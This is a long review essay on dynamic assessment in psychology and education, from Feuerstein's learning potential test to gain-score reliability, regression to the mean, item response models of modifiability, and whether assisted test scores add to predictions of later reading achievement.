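Reuven Feuerstein, an Israeli psychologist who had worked with young immigrants after the Second World War, thought that an examiner should try to change how a person thinks during the test. The Feuerstein Institute (2023) traces his test, originally called the Learning Potential Assessment Device, to his theory of structural cognitive modifiability, which holds that a person's ways of thinking can change lastingly, especially when someone else selects and interprets experiences for them. The institute notes that two reviewers in 1981 saw this approach as a new paradigm that appealed to people disenchanted with conventional tests.

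In a typical session, the examiner works with one person on a varied set of reasoning and memory tasks. If a boy answers before looking at the whole problem, the examiner may cover part of the page, ask him to say what he sees, or have him wait before answering. If he does better, the examiner gives him a similar problem to see whether he now slows down on his own, and then one that looks different. Feuerstein called habits such as hasty or unsystematic searching "deficient cognitive functions". The examiner describes these habits, how far they changed and what help it took to change them, without reducing the result to a score.

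Feuerstein intended to build abilities, so success late in a session is poor evidence of what the person could do at the start, but better evidence that the person can change. Elliott and colleagues report that few educators use his test, later renamed the Learning Propensity Assessment Device, and that critics have found its concepts unclear and its language hard for teachers to follow. They also question the plan behind it, which is to improve schoolwork by finding and correcting deficient functions. They cite a review of 50 studies of cognitively focused instruction for struggling pupils. Few of the studies showed that it was effective, and even fewer did when the programme included no academic teaching.

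In language teaching, much of the fitted kind of assessment goes back to Aljaafreh's study of a tutor and three learners of English. Qin and van Compernolle (2021), in *Computerized dynamic assessment of implicature comprehension in L2 Chinese*, explain that the tutor did not decide on the help beforehand, but started with a vague question, such as "Is there anything wrong with the sentence?", and became more explicit only when the learner needed it. The researchers looked for development both in better language and in a learner needing less help with a similar mistake later.

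The advantage of a conversation is that the tutor may find out why the learner made a mistake. Someone who writes "yesterday I go to the shop" may not know the past tense of "go", or may know it but think that "yesterday" makes it unnecessary. A tutor who asks why the learner wrote "go" can distinguish these cases and give only the missing information. A fixed ladder of hints that ends with the word "went" corrects the sentence either way, but the tester doesn't learn which problem the learner had.

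### What each approach risks

A script can fail because the learner misunderstands a single word. Suppose Ben is working on the number series 1, 4, 9, 16, and the first hint is "look at the gaps". He thinks "gaps" means the blank space at the end of the row. The next hints use the same word, so they don't help either, and he gets the demonstration and the worst possible score. An examiner who was free to ask Ben what he thought a gap was could have cleared up the confusion in a few seconds. He might then have solved the series without being taught anything about number patterns.

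An examiner with that freedom can also give away too much. If the examiner asks "Are you sure it's 7?", Ben learns that 7 is wrong. If the examiner taps the 9 and the 16 while asking him to look again, he knows which numbers to compare. Neither hint would look like teaching in a brief report of the session. A sympathetic examiner who believes that Ben is brighter than his marks suggest may give hints like these to him more often than to Ana, and his results will then seem to confirm the belief.

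A script makes this sort of cheating easier to notice and allows a fairer comparison between people. Qin and van Compernolle point out that open-ended help is sensitive to the individual but takes a lot of labour, whereas a designer can write scripted prompts once and have a computer give them to any number of people.

Which risk matters more depends on the purpose of the test. *Dynamic Testing* (Grigorenko and Sternberg, 1998) describes dynamic testing as a set of procedures for quantifying the potential to learn as well as the processes and products of learning. Researchers in dynamic testing need comparable scores, whereas in dynamic assessment a useful discovery about one child may be worth more than a comparison. Elliott and colleagues describe a visit Elliott made to a leading researcher in the field. When they discussed how the researcher's tests could support work with children, he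 said this was not his concern.

Neither side has yet achieved all it hoped for. Elliott and colleagues conclude that researchers have learned much from dynamic testing about how children solve problems, but that it has not produced significant insights for teaching specific children. Beckmann (2014), in *The umbrella that is too wide and yet too small*, attributes part of the disappointment to vague definitions of what the tests should measure and excessive expectations of how much they would add to other tests. A stricter script would not fix the vague definitions, because examiners can give every child identical hints without knowing whether the score reflects reasoning, attention or willingness to take advice.

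### Would another examiner reach the same result?

It is fairly easy to check whether two examiners watching a recording of a session count the same hints or describe the same difficulties. It is much harder to find out whether another examiner, working with the same child, would have given similar help and reached a similar conclusion. The child can take the test for the first time only once, just as Valsiner and van der Veer's young reader could learn to read only once. If the second examiner gets a better result, the reason may be what the first one taught. Researchers can get round this only by randomly assigning many children to examiners and comparing the averages.

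Direct evidence of that kind is scarce, and figures that look relevant often measure something else. Vogelaar and colleagues, for example, report a reliability of 0.93 (the maximum is 1) for their pretest, which means that the items tended to rank children consistently. This figure doesn't measure agreement between examiners, who gave no help during the pretest. To reduce differences between examiners, the researchers trained them extensively, gave them a strict protocol and didn't tell them which children were gifted, which makes agreement more likely but doesn't show how closely the examiners agreed.

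Reliability was also part of a dispute in 1992, when Craig Frisby and Jeffery Braden criticized Feuerstein's approach on semantic, logical and empirical grounds. Tzuriel (1992) replied in *The dynamic assessment approach* that they had imposed a foreign theoretical paradigm on Feuerstein and ignored recent research supporting the method's reliability and validity. He also accused them of treating cognitive processes as matters of personality and motivation, and of misreading the test's tasks as measures of "social intelligence".

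The complaint about paradigms is not a very convincing defence of the test's results. Feuerstein's followers may reject ordinary scores, but they still claim that a child can do more than an IQ test suggests. A school may act on that claim, so it is fair to ask whether another examiner would have made it. Evidence of reliability would be a better defence. But eight years later, Tzuriel's *Dynamic assessment of young children* (2000) still listed reliability and validity, along with cost and examiner training, among the crucial issues facing the field.

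Better evidence might not end the disagreement about motivation. When an examiner calms an impulsive boy and his score rises, Feuerstein would say that a cognitive function has improved. According to Tzuriel, Frisby and Braden would attribute the change to motivation or personality. The two sides could agree on everything that happened in the session and still disagree about whether the boy's reasoning had changed or had only become visible. To settle that, they would have to agree on whether impulse control is part of the ability the test is supposed to measure.

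Tzuriel (2000) also reports that fitted mediation was more effective than graduated prompts. That is a strong argument for using it in teaching, but the case for using it in testing is less clear, because the help that raises scores the most may also teach the most or give away the most of the answer.

### Comparing the scripted formats

Wood and colleagues combined the results of 35 studies of dynamic reading tests, with a total of 6,683 children. The tests covered hearing and manipulating the sounds in words, matching symbols to sounds, and decoding (sounding out written words). Each study correlated the children's results with their scores on an ordinary test of reading single words, taken at the same time or later. The average correlation was 0.54 for tests with graduated prompts and 0.36 for tests that taught the children and then tested them, sometimes without a pretest.

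The comparison favours graduated prompts, but format may not be the reason. The skill tested also mattered a great deal. The average correlation was 0.56 for decoding and 0.32 for matching symbols to sounds, and several of the lowest correlations for teaching and retesting came from tests of symbols and sounds. Wood and colleagues compared one characteristic at a time, so they could not separate the effect of format from that of skill. Their likely range for the teach-and-retest average, 0.19 to 0.56, also includes the average for graduated prompts. And they cite an earlier review that found no difference in how accurately the two formats identified children with reading disorders.

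They suggest that examiners who teach a lesson vary more than examiners who read out hints, and that this variation weakens the correlation. This is plausible in general, but it doesn't explain all of the weak results. In one of the teach-and-retest studies (Aravena et al., 2018), a computer program did the teaching instead of an examiner, and the correlations still ranged from about 0.02 to 0.39.

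The meta-analysis doesn't compare scripts with fitted help, because Wood and colleagues class every dynamic test of word reading as interventionist. They cite a relevant 2008 review by Caffrey and colleagues but describe its findings inconsistently. In their introduction, they write that tests predicted achievement better when the feedback did not depend on the child's responses, but in their discussion they write the opposite.

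A high correlation with a reading test shows only that a dynamic test ranks children much as the reading test does. That could happen whether the hints revealed skills the children already had or taught them new ones.

### Hints from a computer

A computer can give everyone the same hints, which removes differences between examiners, but a comparison with people who get no hints is still needed. In *Learning Potential as a Dynamic Component of Academic Intelligence*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested Chinese university students on English reading comprehension at two levels of difficulty while recording their brain activity. Working without help, students first answered five multiple-choice questions on a passage. The program then brought back the questions they had got wrong. Students earned three points for answering correctly after being told only that their first answer was wrong,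 two after some relevant information, and one after a more explicit cue.

The average score rose from 45 to 47 on the easier passage and from 30 to 41 on the harder one. But the study had no group that tried the questions again without hints, and the 23 students in the analysis had other reasons to do better. They could reread the passage with no time limit, and they knew that their first choice was wrong, which raises the chance of guessing correctly on a four-option question from a quarter to a third. The researchers report that 34 of the 93 questions that came back after a wrong answer needed no prompt, so a second look was enough to fix more than a third of the mistakes.

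The scoring also guarantees some of the results. The researchers added points to each student's unaided score to get the score with help, so nobody could do worse with help. They found that students with low unaided scores earned more points from hints, and concluded that these students benefited more. But students could earn these points only on questions they had first got wrong, so those with lower scores had more chances to earn them. The pattern would appear even if all the students were equally good at using hints.

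"Learning potential score" doesn't always refer to the same quantity, either. Qin and van Compernolle use Kozulin and Garb's version, which doubles the score with help, subtracts the score without it and divides the result by the maximum score. Someone who goes from 4 to 8 out of 10 gets (16 − 4)/10 = 1.2, and someone who had 8 from the start gets (16 − 8)/10 = 0.8. Chen and colleagues divide the score with help by the maximum, which gives both people 0.8. Their version should therefore correlate perfectly with the score with help. They report correlations of 0.997 for the easier passage but 0.027 for the harder one, so at least one of these scores probably does not follow the stated formula.

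*Dynamic Testing in a Heterogeneous Clinical Sample* (Hendriks, Vogelaar and colleagues, 2025) had better comparison groups than the study of Dutch schoolchildren. It gave a computerized version of the box analogies to 40 adult psychiatric patients in the Netherlands. Everyone took a pretest and a posttest of ten items. Between the tests, 14 people worked through six more items with up to four hints on each, 15 worked through the same six without hints, and 11 did no extra items. The group that practiced without hints, which the schoolchildren study lacked, makes it possible to separate the effect of the hints from the effect of extra practice.

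Automating the test caused problems. Some patients had trouble using the mouse or forgot what the buttons did. Each phase should have taken 20 to 30 minutes, but the test lasted up to two and a half hours in some cases. The program could not always distinguish the geometric shapes, which a person watching could have done, so it gave six people too many hints, and the researchers left all the training-phase results out of their analysis.

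The pretest and posttest scores were still usable. On average, people who got hints gained 3.57 items, people who practised without hints gained 2.60, and people who only took the two tests gained 2.18. Without the comparison groups, the researchers might have credited the hints with the whole 3.57-item gain, even though people who only took the tests gained well over half as much. The differences between the groups were not statistically significant. The groups were too small to rule out a useful effect of the hints, but the study gives little evidence for one.

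## How far can a gain score be trusted?

A comparison group can show how much help raised scores on average, but an examiner usually wants to know about individuals. An individual's gain is the difference between two imperfect scores, so luck on either test can change it. Ana gained five marks from the lesson and Ben gained one, but Ana may not benefit more from instruction than Ben does. Psychologists have disagreed for decades about whether gain scores are worth using.

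### Why subtraction magnifies luck

Classical test theory treats a pupil's score as a true score plus a random error. The true score is the average the pupil would get over many equivalent tests, if taking them taught the pupil nothing. The error includes such things as lucky guesses and lapses of attention. A test's reliability is the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences in true scores. (Variance is a measure of spread, the square of the standard deviation.)

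Suppose that a pretest and a posttest each have a standard deviation of 10 points and a reliability of 0.80. Each then has a variance of 100, of which 20 is error. The correlation between them is 0.70, because pupils who do well on one tend to do well on the other. Subtraction removes much of what the two scores have in common, so the gains vary less than the scores do:

variance of the gains = 100 + 100 − 2 × 0.70 × 10 × 10 = 60

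Luck on the pretest is unrelated to luck on the posttest, so the errors don't cancel, and their variances add up to 40. Only 20 of the 60 points of variance in the gains therefore come from real differences in how much pupils improved, which gives the gain a reliability of 20/60, or 0.33. If one pupil gains nine points more than another, the best estimate of the real difference, judging by the gains alone, is three points.

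For any two tests with standard deviations s₁ and s₂, reliabilities R₁ and R₂, and correlation r, the formula is:

reliability of the gain = (R₁s₁² + R₂s₂² − 2rs₁s₂) / (s₁² + s₂² − 2rs₁s₂)

The denominator is the variance of the gains, and the numerator is the part of that variance that comes from true scores. The term 2rs₁s₂ appears in both because only true scores make the two tests correlate when errors are unrelated.

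Cronbach and Furby concluded in *How We Should Measure "Change"* (1970) that gain scores are rarely useful, however carefully adjusted. They also doubted that a gain measures any single attribute. For instance, when people practise a coordination task, those who understand the instructions quickest seem to improve fastest at first. After that, they have nothing more to gain from understanding, while slower starters are still catching up. Two people may therefore gain the same amount in the same session for different reasons.

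Rogosa and Willett replied in 1983. In Harvard Graduate School of Education's *Selected Papers on the Measurement of Change*, Willett describes their article as disputing the "standard myth" that difference scores are always unreliable. The formula shows why both sides can be right. The figure of 0.33 assumes that pupils finish in much the same order as they started, with the same spread of scores. If the correlation were 0.40 instead of 0.70, the gains would have a variance of 120, of which 40 would still be error, so their reliability would be 0.67. A low correlation between two reliable tests means that pupils really improved by different amounts, and a dynamic test is meant to detect those differences.

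Williams and Zimmerman, in *Are Simple Gain Scores Obsolete?*, object to the assumption that pretest and posttest scores are equally spread. Teaching often widens the spread, especially in a subject that hardly anyone knew beforehand. If the posttest's standard deviation is 20 instead of 10, with the reliabilities and correlation as before, the gains have a variance of 220, of which 100 is error, and their reliability is about 0.55. When two tests are equally reliable, gains are least reliable if the standard deviations are equal, which is what textbooks that condemn gain scores usually assume. Williams and Zimmerman add that the errors on the two tests may be related, because a pupil with a headache may do badly on both. Some of the error then cancels, and the formula underestimates the gain's reliability.

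Figures from an actual dynamic test suggest that neither side should be too confident. In *Measuring and Validating Cognitive Modifiability as an Ability*, Embretson (1992) gave American Air Force recruits a test of mentally folding flat shapes into cubes. They took it once unaided, again after training with hinged wooden models, and a third time after a lesson on strategy. The standard deviation rose from 14.5 to 18.2 and then to 19.5, and the two later tests correlated 0.77 and 0.69 with the first. If every test had a reliability of 0.80, the formula gives the gain a reliability of about 0.20 after the models and 0.41 after the strategy lesson. With a test reliability of 0.90, those figures would be 0.60 and 0.70, so a modest improvement in the tests can make the gain much more reliable.

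An average gain can be accurate even when individual gains are unreliable. If a lesson raised every pupil's true score by exactly five marks, the measured gains would differ only by luck, so their reliability would be zero. Their average could still be very close to five marks.

### Regression to the mean and ceiling effects

Children who do exceptionally well on a test are more likely than others to have been lucky. On a retest their luck is only average, so as a group they tend to score closer to the mean, even if nothing has happened to them in between. This effect, called regression to the mean, also tends to raise the scores of children who did exceptionally badly.

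Suppose an IQ test has an average of 100 and the same spread on two occasions, with the reliability of 0.80 and the correlation of 0.70 used above. Children who score 130 the first time will average 121 the second. Their true scores the first time average 124, so six of the nine lost points are due to luck. The other three come from real changes in children's relative positions. By the same arithmetic, children who first score 70 will average 79. An examiner who gave this second group a lesson between the tests might credit the lesson with nine points that the children would have gained anyway.

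The effect can also distort comparisons between groups, because children's scores regress towards the average of their own group. A widely circulated British chart from 2003 seemed to show that able children from poor families achieve much less than equally able children from wealthy families. The University of Warwick's *Regression to the mean* describes the pattern as a statistical artefact. If poor children score lower on average, a poor child with a very high score is more likely to have been lucky than a wealthy child with the same score. The same distortion can occur in dynamic assessment when an examiner matches pupils from two communities on their pretest scores and then compares their gains.

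Regression doesn't always make high scorers lose points. If the spread of scores doubled between the two tests, children who first scored 130 would average 142, though they would be closer to the mean relative to the new spread. Rogosa lists "You can't avoid regression toward the mean" among the myths about longitudinal research on a page at Stanford University.

A test that is too easy creates a different problem, known as a ceiling effect. A pupil who starts with nine out of ten can gain only one mark, however much they learn. If everyone gets full marks on the posttest, each pupil's gain is ten minus their pretest score, so the gains are exactly as reliable as the pretest. A reliability of 0.80 would look respectable, but the gains would contain no information about who had learned more.

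### Does regression explain Vygotsky's table?

In his 1933 lecture, Vygotsky presents a puzzle based on work by Terman in the United States, Burt in England and Blonsky in Moscow. Children who enter school with an IQ above 110 tend to lose points during their school years, those between 90 and 110 tend to stay level, and those between 70 and 90 tend to gain. A table ranks the groups by change in IQ, which reverses their order at entry.

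He argues that most high scorers owe their early lead to educated homes with books. These children have already used up much of their zone of proximal development, so they have less room to grow. School then makes conditions more equal, and the high and low groups converge over four years. He says this describes more than 70% of the high scorers, though a little later he puts it at about 57%, based on two schools.

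Regression would produce the same ranking even if schooling had no effect on intelligence, so the table is not evidence for Vygotsky's explanation. It doesn't refute his explanation either, because regression and a fading home advantage could both have contributed. The table gives only ranks, not the size of the changes or the correlation between the two tests, so we can't tell whether the high group lost more than expected from regression alone.

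Vygotsky knew that group statistics can mislead. He says that most coughs in autumn are flu and clear up within a week, but that it would be wrong to conclude the same of all coughs, since the coughs in a tuberculosis ward would not. He was worried about mixing different kinds of children in one group. He does not discuss error in the IQ scores themselves.

Better data could separate the two explanations. If school really brings children's IQs closer together, their overall spread should shrink over the four years, whereas regression alone would leave it unchanged. Among children who enter school with the same high IQ, those from educated homes should lose more than the others if Vygotsky's account is right, because their advantage was temporary, but less if the cause is regression, because their group's average is higher.

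### Who gained more depends on the scale

Even when scores contain no error, two people can disagree about who improved more. The same lecture describes one group of pupils whose reading speed rises from 20 to 30 words a minute in their first year of school, and another whose speed rises from 5 to 15.

| | Before | After | Difference | Ratio | Time to read 60 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster readers | 20 words a minute | 30 | 10 | 1.5 | from 3 minutes to 2 |
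| Slower readers | 5 words a minute | 15 | 10 | 3 | from 12 minutes to 4 |

Both groups gained the same number of words a minute. The slower readers did twice as well as the faster readers when the gain is measured as a ratio, and eight times as well when it is measured as time saved. A school that counted only whether pupils could read 25 words a minute would credit all the progress to the faster group.

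Vygotsky used the ratio, which he called relative achievement. He describes a rule, used in some schools, that pupils should be moved to special schools only if both their marks and their relative achievement are low. A school that used differences instead could have moved different children. More practice or a longer test would not settle which scale is right, because the answer depends on what counts as the same amount of learning at different levels of skill.

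On a test, going from solving four number series to solving nine shows as much improvement as going from zero to five only if each extra series represents an equal step in ability.

### Scores that avoid the subtraction

The simplest remedy is to use the posttest alone. Stevenson notes in *Puzzling with potential* (2012) that this is the most common measure of children's potential in dynamic testing. It works well for comparing treatments if the experimenter assigns pupils at random, because the groups then start out equal on average and any later difference beyond chance comes from the treatment. It is much weaker for comparing individuals, because a pupil with a high posttest score may have learned a lot or may already have been able to do the task.

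A residual gain is the posttest score minus the score predicted from the pretest. If pupils who start with four usually finish with seven, Ana's nine gives her a residual of +2 and Ben's five gives him −2. Residual gains allow a fairer comparison of pupils with different starting points, but the comparison assumes that the pretest predicts the posttest in the same way for all of them. With the equal standard deviations, reliabilities of 0.80 and correlation of 0.70 used earlier, the residual gain's reliability is about 0.42, only slightly higher than the plain gain's.

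Cronbach and Furby warn that a residual is not a corrected gain, because the predictable part of an improvement may be real. If a lesson taught every pupil the same amount, all the true residuals would be zero. They think it sensible to look for people who did better than expected, preferably using more information than one pretest, but find it very hard to rule out luck.

Counting hints also avoids subtraction, but it assumes that hints are equal units, or that the examiner knows how much each is worth. Going from one hint to two may mean much less than going from five to six if the sixth is a full demonstration. Navarro, Mourgues-Codern and colleagues (2018), in *Integrating Curriculum-Based Dynamic Assessment in Computerized Adaptive Testing*, assigned each prompt a value in a reading test for Chilean pupils. Even with good values, the count partly measures initial ability. A pupil who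 solves every item alone needs no hints, so the examiner learns nothing about how that pupil responds to help.

### Embretson's model of ability and modifiability

Item response theory tackles the scale problem by estimating a person's ability and each item's difficulty on the same scale. In its simplest version, the Rasch model, the chance of a correct answer depends only on the difference between the two:

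P(correct) = exp(θ − b) / (1 + exp(θ − b))

Here θ is the person's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and exp is the exponential function. When θ equals b, the chance of success is 50%. Each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7, wherever the person starts. Navarro and colleagues explain that other versions of the theory also account for how sharply an item distinguishes stronger from weaker pupils and how easily someone can guess the answer.

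Embretson (1991), in *A Multidimensional Latent Trait Model for Measuring Learning and Change*, extended the Rasch model to repeated tests. On the first test, performance depends on initial ability, θ₁. Each later test adds a further quantity, which Embretson calls a modifiability, for the change since the test before it. On the kth test the equation is:

P(correct) = exp(θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θₖ − b) / (1 + exp(θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θₖ − b))

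Suppose two children try an item of difficulty 1 before and after a lesson. Their initial abilities are 0 and −2, and the lesson adds a modifiability of 1 to each. The first child's chance of success rises from 27% to 50%, and the second's from 5% to 12%. Gains in raw marks would suggest that the first child learned about three times as much, but in the model both changed equally. This settles the question of scale only if one accepts that multiplying the odds by the same factor is the same amount of learning.

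The model also assumes that the test measures the same thing on each occasion. Cho, Athay and Preacher (2013) stress in *Measuring change for a multidimensional test* that change scores are valid only if this holds, and they checked whether items had become easier or harder for pupils of the same ability. Embretson's 1992 study kept each item's difficulty fixed across the three tests, but it found that some kinds of item became relatively easier after training, particularly those that recruits could solve without mental folding. So the model was at best an approximation for this test.

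Some old problems also remained. The model cannot estimate an ability for anyone who scores zero or full marks, so the analysis of accuracy excluded 78 of the 582 recruits. It also makes no allowance for guessing, though the items had four options. More importantly, Embretson reports that estimates of modifiability correlate 0.953 with raw gains, so the two rank people in almost the same order. If luck distorts the raw gains, it will distort the modifiabilities too. The recruits' two modifiabilities correlated −0.25, as one would expect if a lucky score on the second test raised the first estimate and lowered the next.

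Stevenson used item response models in a study of 252 Dutch children aged roughly five to nine, who solved picture analogies before and after training. Half were randomly assigned to receive graduated prompts, and the rest learned only whether their answers were right. The children given prompts improved more. Because assignment was random, this comparison does not depend on measuring each child's gain accurately. In both groups, children with lower initial ability improved more. That finding is harder to interpret because the study had no untrained group to show how much such children would have improved on a retest alone.

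### Estimating where growth will stop

Willett found that one or two extra test occasions make estimates of individual change much more reliable. In a dynamic test, however, each extra test also gives people practice. People can even learn within a single test as they repeat the operations it requires, and Lozano and Revuelta (2021) model this learning in *A Bayesian Generalized Explanatory Item Response Model to Account for Learning*. Practice is less of a problem for language models, whose weights stay the same between trials.

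Dumas and McNeish (2017), in *Dynamic Measurement Modeling*, use tests taken over a longer period, with ordinary schooling in place of the examiner's help. They argue that a test taken at one time underestimates the potential of pupils who have had fewer opportunities to learn. Their method fits a growth curve to each pupil's scores, typically one that rises quickly and then flattens. The level at which it flattens is the pupil's estimated capacity. McNeish and Dumas (2017), in *Nonlinear Growth Models as Measurement Models*, distinguish this capacity from ability, the skill a pupil has at a given time, and from availability, the gap between ability and capacity.

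The obvious risk is extrapolation. Suppose one pupil scores 20, 33, 43 and 50 after one, two, three and four years, and another scores 19, 33, 44 and 52. A simple flattening curve fits each set of scores, but the first levels off at 100 and the second at 120 (the curves are 100t/(4 + t) and 120t/(5.2 + t), where t is the number of years). Differences of one or two marks, well within ordinary error, lead to a 20-mark difference in estimated capacity.

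Fitting such a curve also assumes that growth will continue in the same pattern. A pupil who moves to a better school may exceed the estimate. *A seasonal dynamic measurement model for summer learning loss* (2021) accounts for the skills pupils lose over the summer, and Dong (2021), in *Moving Past 'One Size Fits All'*, developed an index to detect individuals whose growth does not fit the model.

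### What a reliable gain leaves open

None of these methods distinguishes help that reveals an existing ability from help that builds a new one, because reliability concerns only whether differences between people are consistent. In a class, half the pupils might know how to solve number series but misread the instructions, while the other half have never seen the method and learn it in the lesson. If every pupil's score rises from four to nine, even a perfect test would give them all the same gain, residual and modifiability.

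Embretson went further than most by looking at how people solved the items as well as how many they solved. Before training, cubes that required mentally carrying only one side along during folding were much easier than those that required carrying two or three, but the difference was smaller afterwards. This suggests that recruits were now folding more consistently, and had not merely become more confident or more used to the test. But some may already have been able to fold shapes in their heads, and started doing so regularly only when the wooden models showed them what the task required. In an earlier study, Embretson found that practice alone raised scores by about half as much as training with the models.

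## Does performance with help predict later learning better than performance alone?

Even a reliable gain score is useless if pupils who gain more in the test do no better at school afterwards. Advocates of dynamic assessment have therefore relied heavily on evidence about how well it predicts later performance. Navarro and Lara (2017), in *Dynamic Assessment of Reading Difficulties*, treat it as established that dynamic assessment predicts academic performance better than conventional tests.

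People who say that performance with help predicts later learning may mean any of three things. The weakest claim is that scores with help correlate with later achievement. A stronger claim is that they correlate with it more closely than static scores, which come from tests taken without help. The third, which psychologists call incremental validity, is that they improve a prediction that already uses static scores. The third claim can be true when the second is false, and it matters most to a school that already gives static tests.

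### What it means to add to a prediction

Ana and Ben had the same unaided score, so a static test predicts the same maths mark for both next year, although Ana gained more from the lesson. Suppose a researcher follows many pupils with that unaided score. If those with large gains later get better marks than those with small gains, the dynamic test has incremental validity. If they don't, the gain adds nothing to the static test's prediction. Posttest scores across the whole class might still correlate well with later marks, because they partly reflect what pupils could do before the lesson.

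Researchers usually measure the addition with multiple regression, a method that finds the best weighted combination of several scores for predicting an outcome. They work out how much of the variance in the outcome the static tests explain, then add the dynamic test and see how far that share rises. With one test of each kind, the share that both explain together is:

R² = (a² + b² − 2abc) / (1 − c²)

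Here a is the static test's correlation with the outcome, b is the dynamic test's correlation with the outcome, and c is the correlation between the two tests. The static test alone explains a². Three invented cases show how the addition varies:

| Static test with outcome (a) | Dynamic test with outcome (b) | Static with dynamic (c) | Static alone explains | Both explain | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
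| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 25% | 31% | 6 points |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 25% | 26% | 1 point |
| 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 25% | 31% | 6 points |

In the first two cases, the two tests predict equally well on their own, but the dynamic test adds little when both rank the pupils in nearly the same order. In the last case, the dynamic test is a much worse predictor on its own, yet it adds six points because it carries different information.

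The improvement may not come from the help, however. A second static test would also improve the prediction, because luck affects two scores together less than it affects one. Suppose two versions of a static test correlate 0.60 with each other and 0.50 with the outcome. The calculation is then the same as in the first row of the table, so the second version adds six points even though it includes no help. If the two versions correlate 0.80, the second adds about three. Most studies of dynamic tests reduce this problem by controlling for several static tests, but a small improvement is still weak evidence that the response to help is what improves the prediction.

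### Do assisted scores predict achievement more closely?

There is good evidence for the first claim, at least in reading. Wood, Biggs and Molnar (2024), in *Dynamic assessments of word reading skills*, combined 192 results from 35 studies of children aged four to ten. On average, dynamic tests correlated 0.49 with measures of word reading, so the two shared about a quarter of their variance. However, such a correlation doesn't always show that a dynamic test predicts later reading, because researchers can give both tests in the same week.

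The second claim has less support. Caffrey, Fuchs and Fuchs (2008) reviewed 24 studies covering many kinds of achievement and found that dynamic and static scores correlated about equally with future achievement, according to *Dynamic assessment as a predictor of reading development* (Dixon, Oxley and colleagues, 2022). Navarro and Lara's statement is therefore too strong in general, though it could still hold for particular groups. It is also hard to predict achievement better than static tests do. *When, How, and If Intelligence Testing Matters for Academic Achievement* (Frey and Niileksela, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of 240 studies in which intelligence correlated 0.54 with school grades on average.

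In *Differential Effects of Social and Digital Feedback Interventions*, Büchli, Beckmann and Troche (2026) gave 279 fifth and sixth graders in Swiss schools a test built around the same 16 figure analogies. They randomly assigned 90 pupils to work alone, 107 to get graduated help from a tablet after mistakes, and 82 to get equivalent help from an instructor sitting beside them. Test scores correlated with average grades at 0.48 when pupils worked alone, 0.47 with help from the tablet, and 0.23 with help from the instructor.

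Two weeks later, all the pupils took the static version. Those who had worked alone the first time averaged 6.4 out of 16, those helped by the tablet 7.8, and those helped by the instructor 9.7. The instructor's help therefore taught pupils the most, but their first scores, obtained with that help, were the least related to grades. Büchli and colleagues suggest that the instructor kept children attentive and persistent, so the score no longer reflected how well they could do this on their own, whereas grades do. They also suggest that the score may capture potential that grades miss. That could be true, but it would need support from another measure of the children's progress, because otherwise a low correlation with grades could be used as evidence for any test.

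The low figure may also be partly due to chance. With groups of 90 and 82, the difference between 0.48 and 0.23 is not quite statistically significant by the usual standard (two-sided p ≈ 0.06). When the researchers left out the pupils with the highest grades, the tablet version correlated better with grades than the static version (0.34 against 0.14), but they had not planned this analysis, and only 136 pupils remained in the two groups.

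Büchli and colleagues describe their main result as a lack of incremental utility, but they compared correlations between separate groups, which tests whether assisted scores correlate more strongly with grades than unaided scores do. To test whether assisted scores add to what unaided scores predict, they would have needed both scores from the same children. The grades also came from the previous school year, so the study doesn't show how well any of the scores predict later learning.

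### What help adds once static scores are known

Caffrey, Fuchs and Fuchs did find support for the third claim. Dynamic scores correlated no better with achievement than static ones, but they explained additional variance in reading, writing, mathematics and some other outcomes. Dixon and colleagues looked for this additional variance in 18 studies that tested children and measured their reading later. Beyond what static tests explained, dynamic tests of hearing and manipulating sounds explained another 4% to 21% of the variance in how accurately children read words, and dynamic tests of decoding explained another 1% to 17%. The median addition was about 5%.

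Explaining another 5% of the variance modestly improves prediction for an individual child. Suppose static tests explain 40% of the variance in scores on a reading test with a standard deviation of 15 points. The typical prediction error is then 11.6 points, and adding a dynamic test that explains another 5% reduces it to 11.1.

The studies with the fewest controls report the largest improvements in prediction. Hamavandi and colleagues tested 50 teenage girls in Iran on working out the meaning of English words from their parts, such as "beastly" from "beast". The dynamic version of the test added 33.4% to the prediction of reading comprehension, but the only other predictor was the static version. In Chile, Navarro and Mourgues-Codern tested 813 pupils on grammar with graduated prompts. The dynamic score added 4–5% after controlling for earlier reading comprehension, but this addition was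 no longer significant once they also controlled for non-verbal reasoning. In a similar study by Navarro and colleagues, which followed 324 pupils for five months, dynamic scores still improved prediction after the same two controls.

Fuchs and colleagues had perhaps the most demanding set of controls. They tested 318 American first graders on learning to decode invented words, and measured their reading comprehension more than a year later. After controlling for letter naming, vocabulary, listening comprehension, reading fluency, IQ, attention and other measures, they found that the dynamic test explained an additional 1% of the variance in reading comprehension. That is small, but hard to attribute to a gap in the static tests. Dixon and colleagues also quote figures as high as 82% from a German study, but this is the variance that all its predictors explained together, not what the dynamic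 test added.

In a Dutch study, Gruhn and colleagues gave 275 children a computerized comprehension test with one hint after each wrong answer, and scored first attempts separately from second attempts made after the hint. First attempts predicted growth in comprehension, but second attempts did not. Dixon and colleagues suggest that one hint may be too little and the follow-up too short. Still, a dynamic test can predict well because of the unaided work it includes.

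As with a high correlation, even a large addition would not show whether the help revealed an ability or built one.

### Finding the children who will struggle

Schools often want to know which children are likely to have serious trouble with reading, rather than exactly how well each child will read. Researchers judge a test for this purpose by its sensitivity, the share of children with a reading disorder whom it flags, and its specificity, the share of children without one whom it does not flag. If 20 of 200 children will turn out to have a reading disorder, a test with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity flags 16 of them, but also 36 of the other 180, so most of the children it flags will not have a reading disorder.

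Changing the cut-off score improves one kind of success but worsens the other. A common measure that doesn't depend on the cut-off is the area under the curve, or AUC. It is the chance that the test ranks a randomly chosen child with the disorder as more at risk than a randomly chosen child without it. Random guessing would give 0.5, and researchers usually call anything above 0.8 excellent.

Dixon, Oxley and Nash (2022), in *Does Dynamic Assessment Offer An Alternative Approach to Identifying Reading Disorder?*, reviewed 15 studies of this kind. Dynamic tests of decoding typically reached an AUC of 0.8 or more, sometimes without any static test. In some studies they did better than static tests, but combining the two worked best. Compton and colleagues, for instance, found that adding either a single dynamic test or five weeks of progress checks to a set of static tests significantly improved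 how well they classified first graders.

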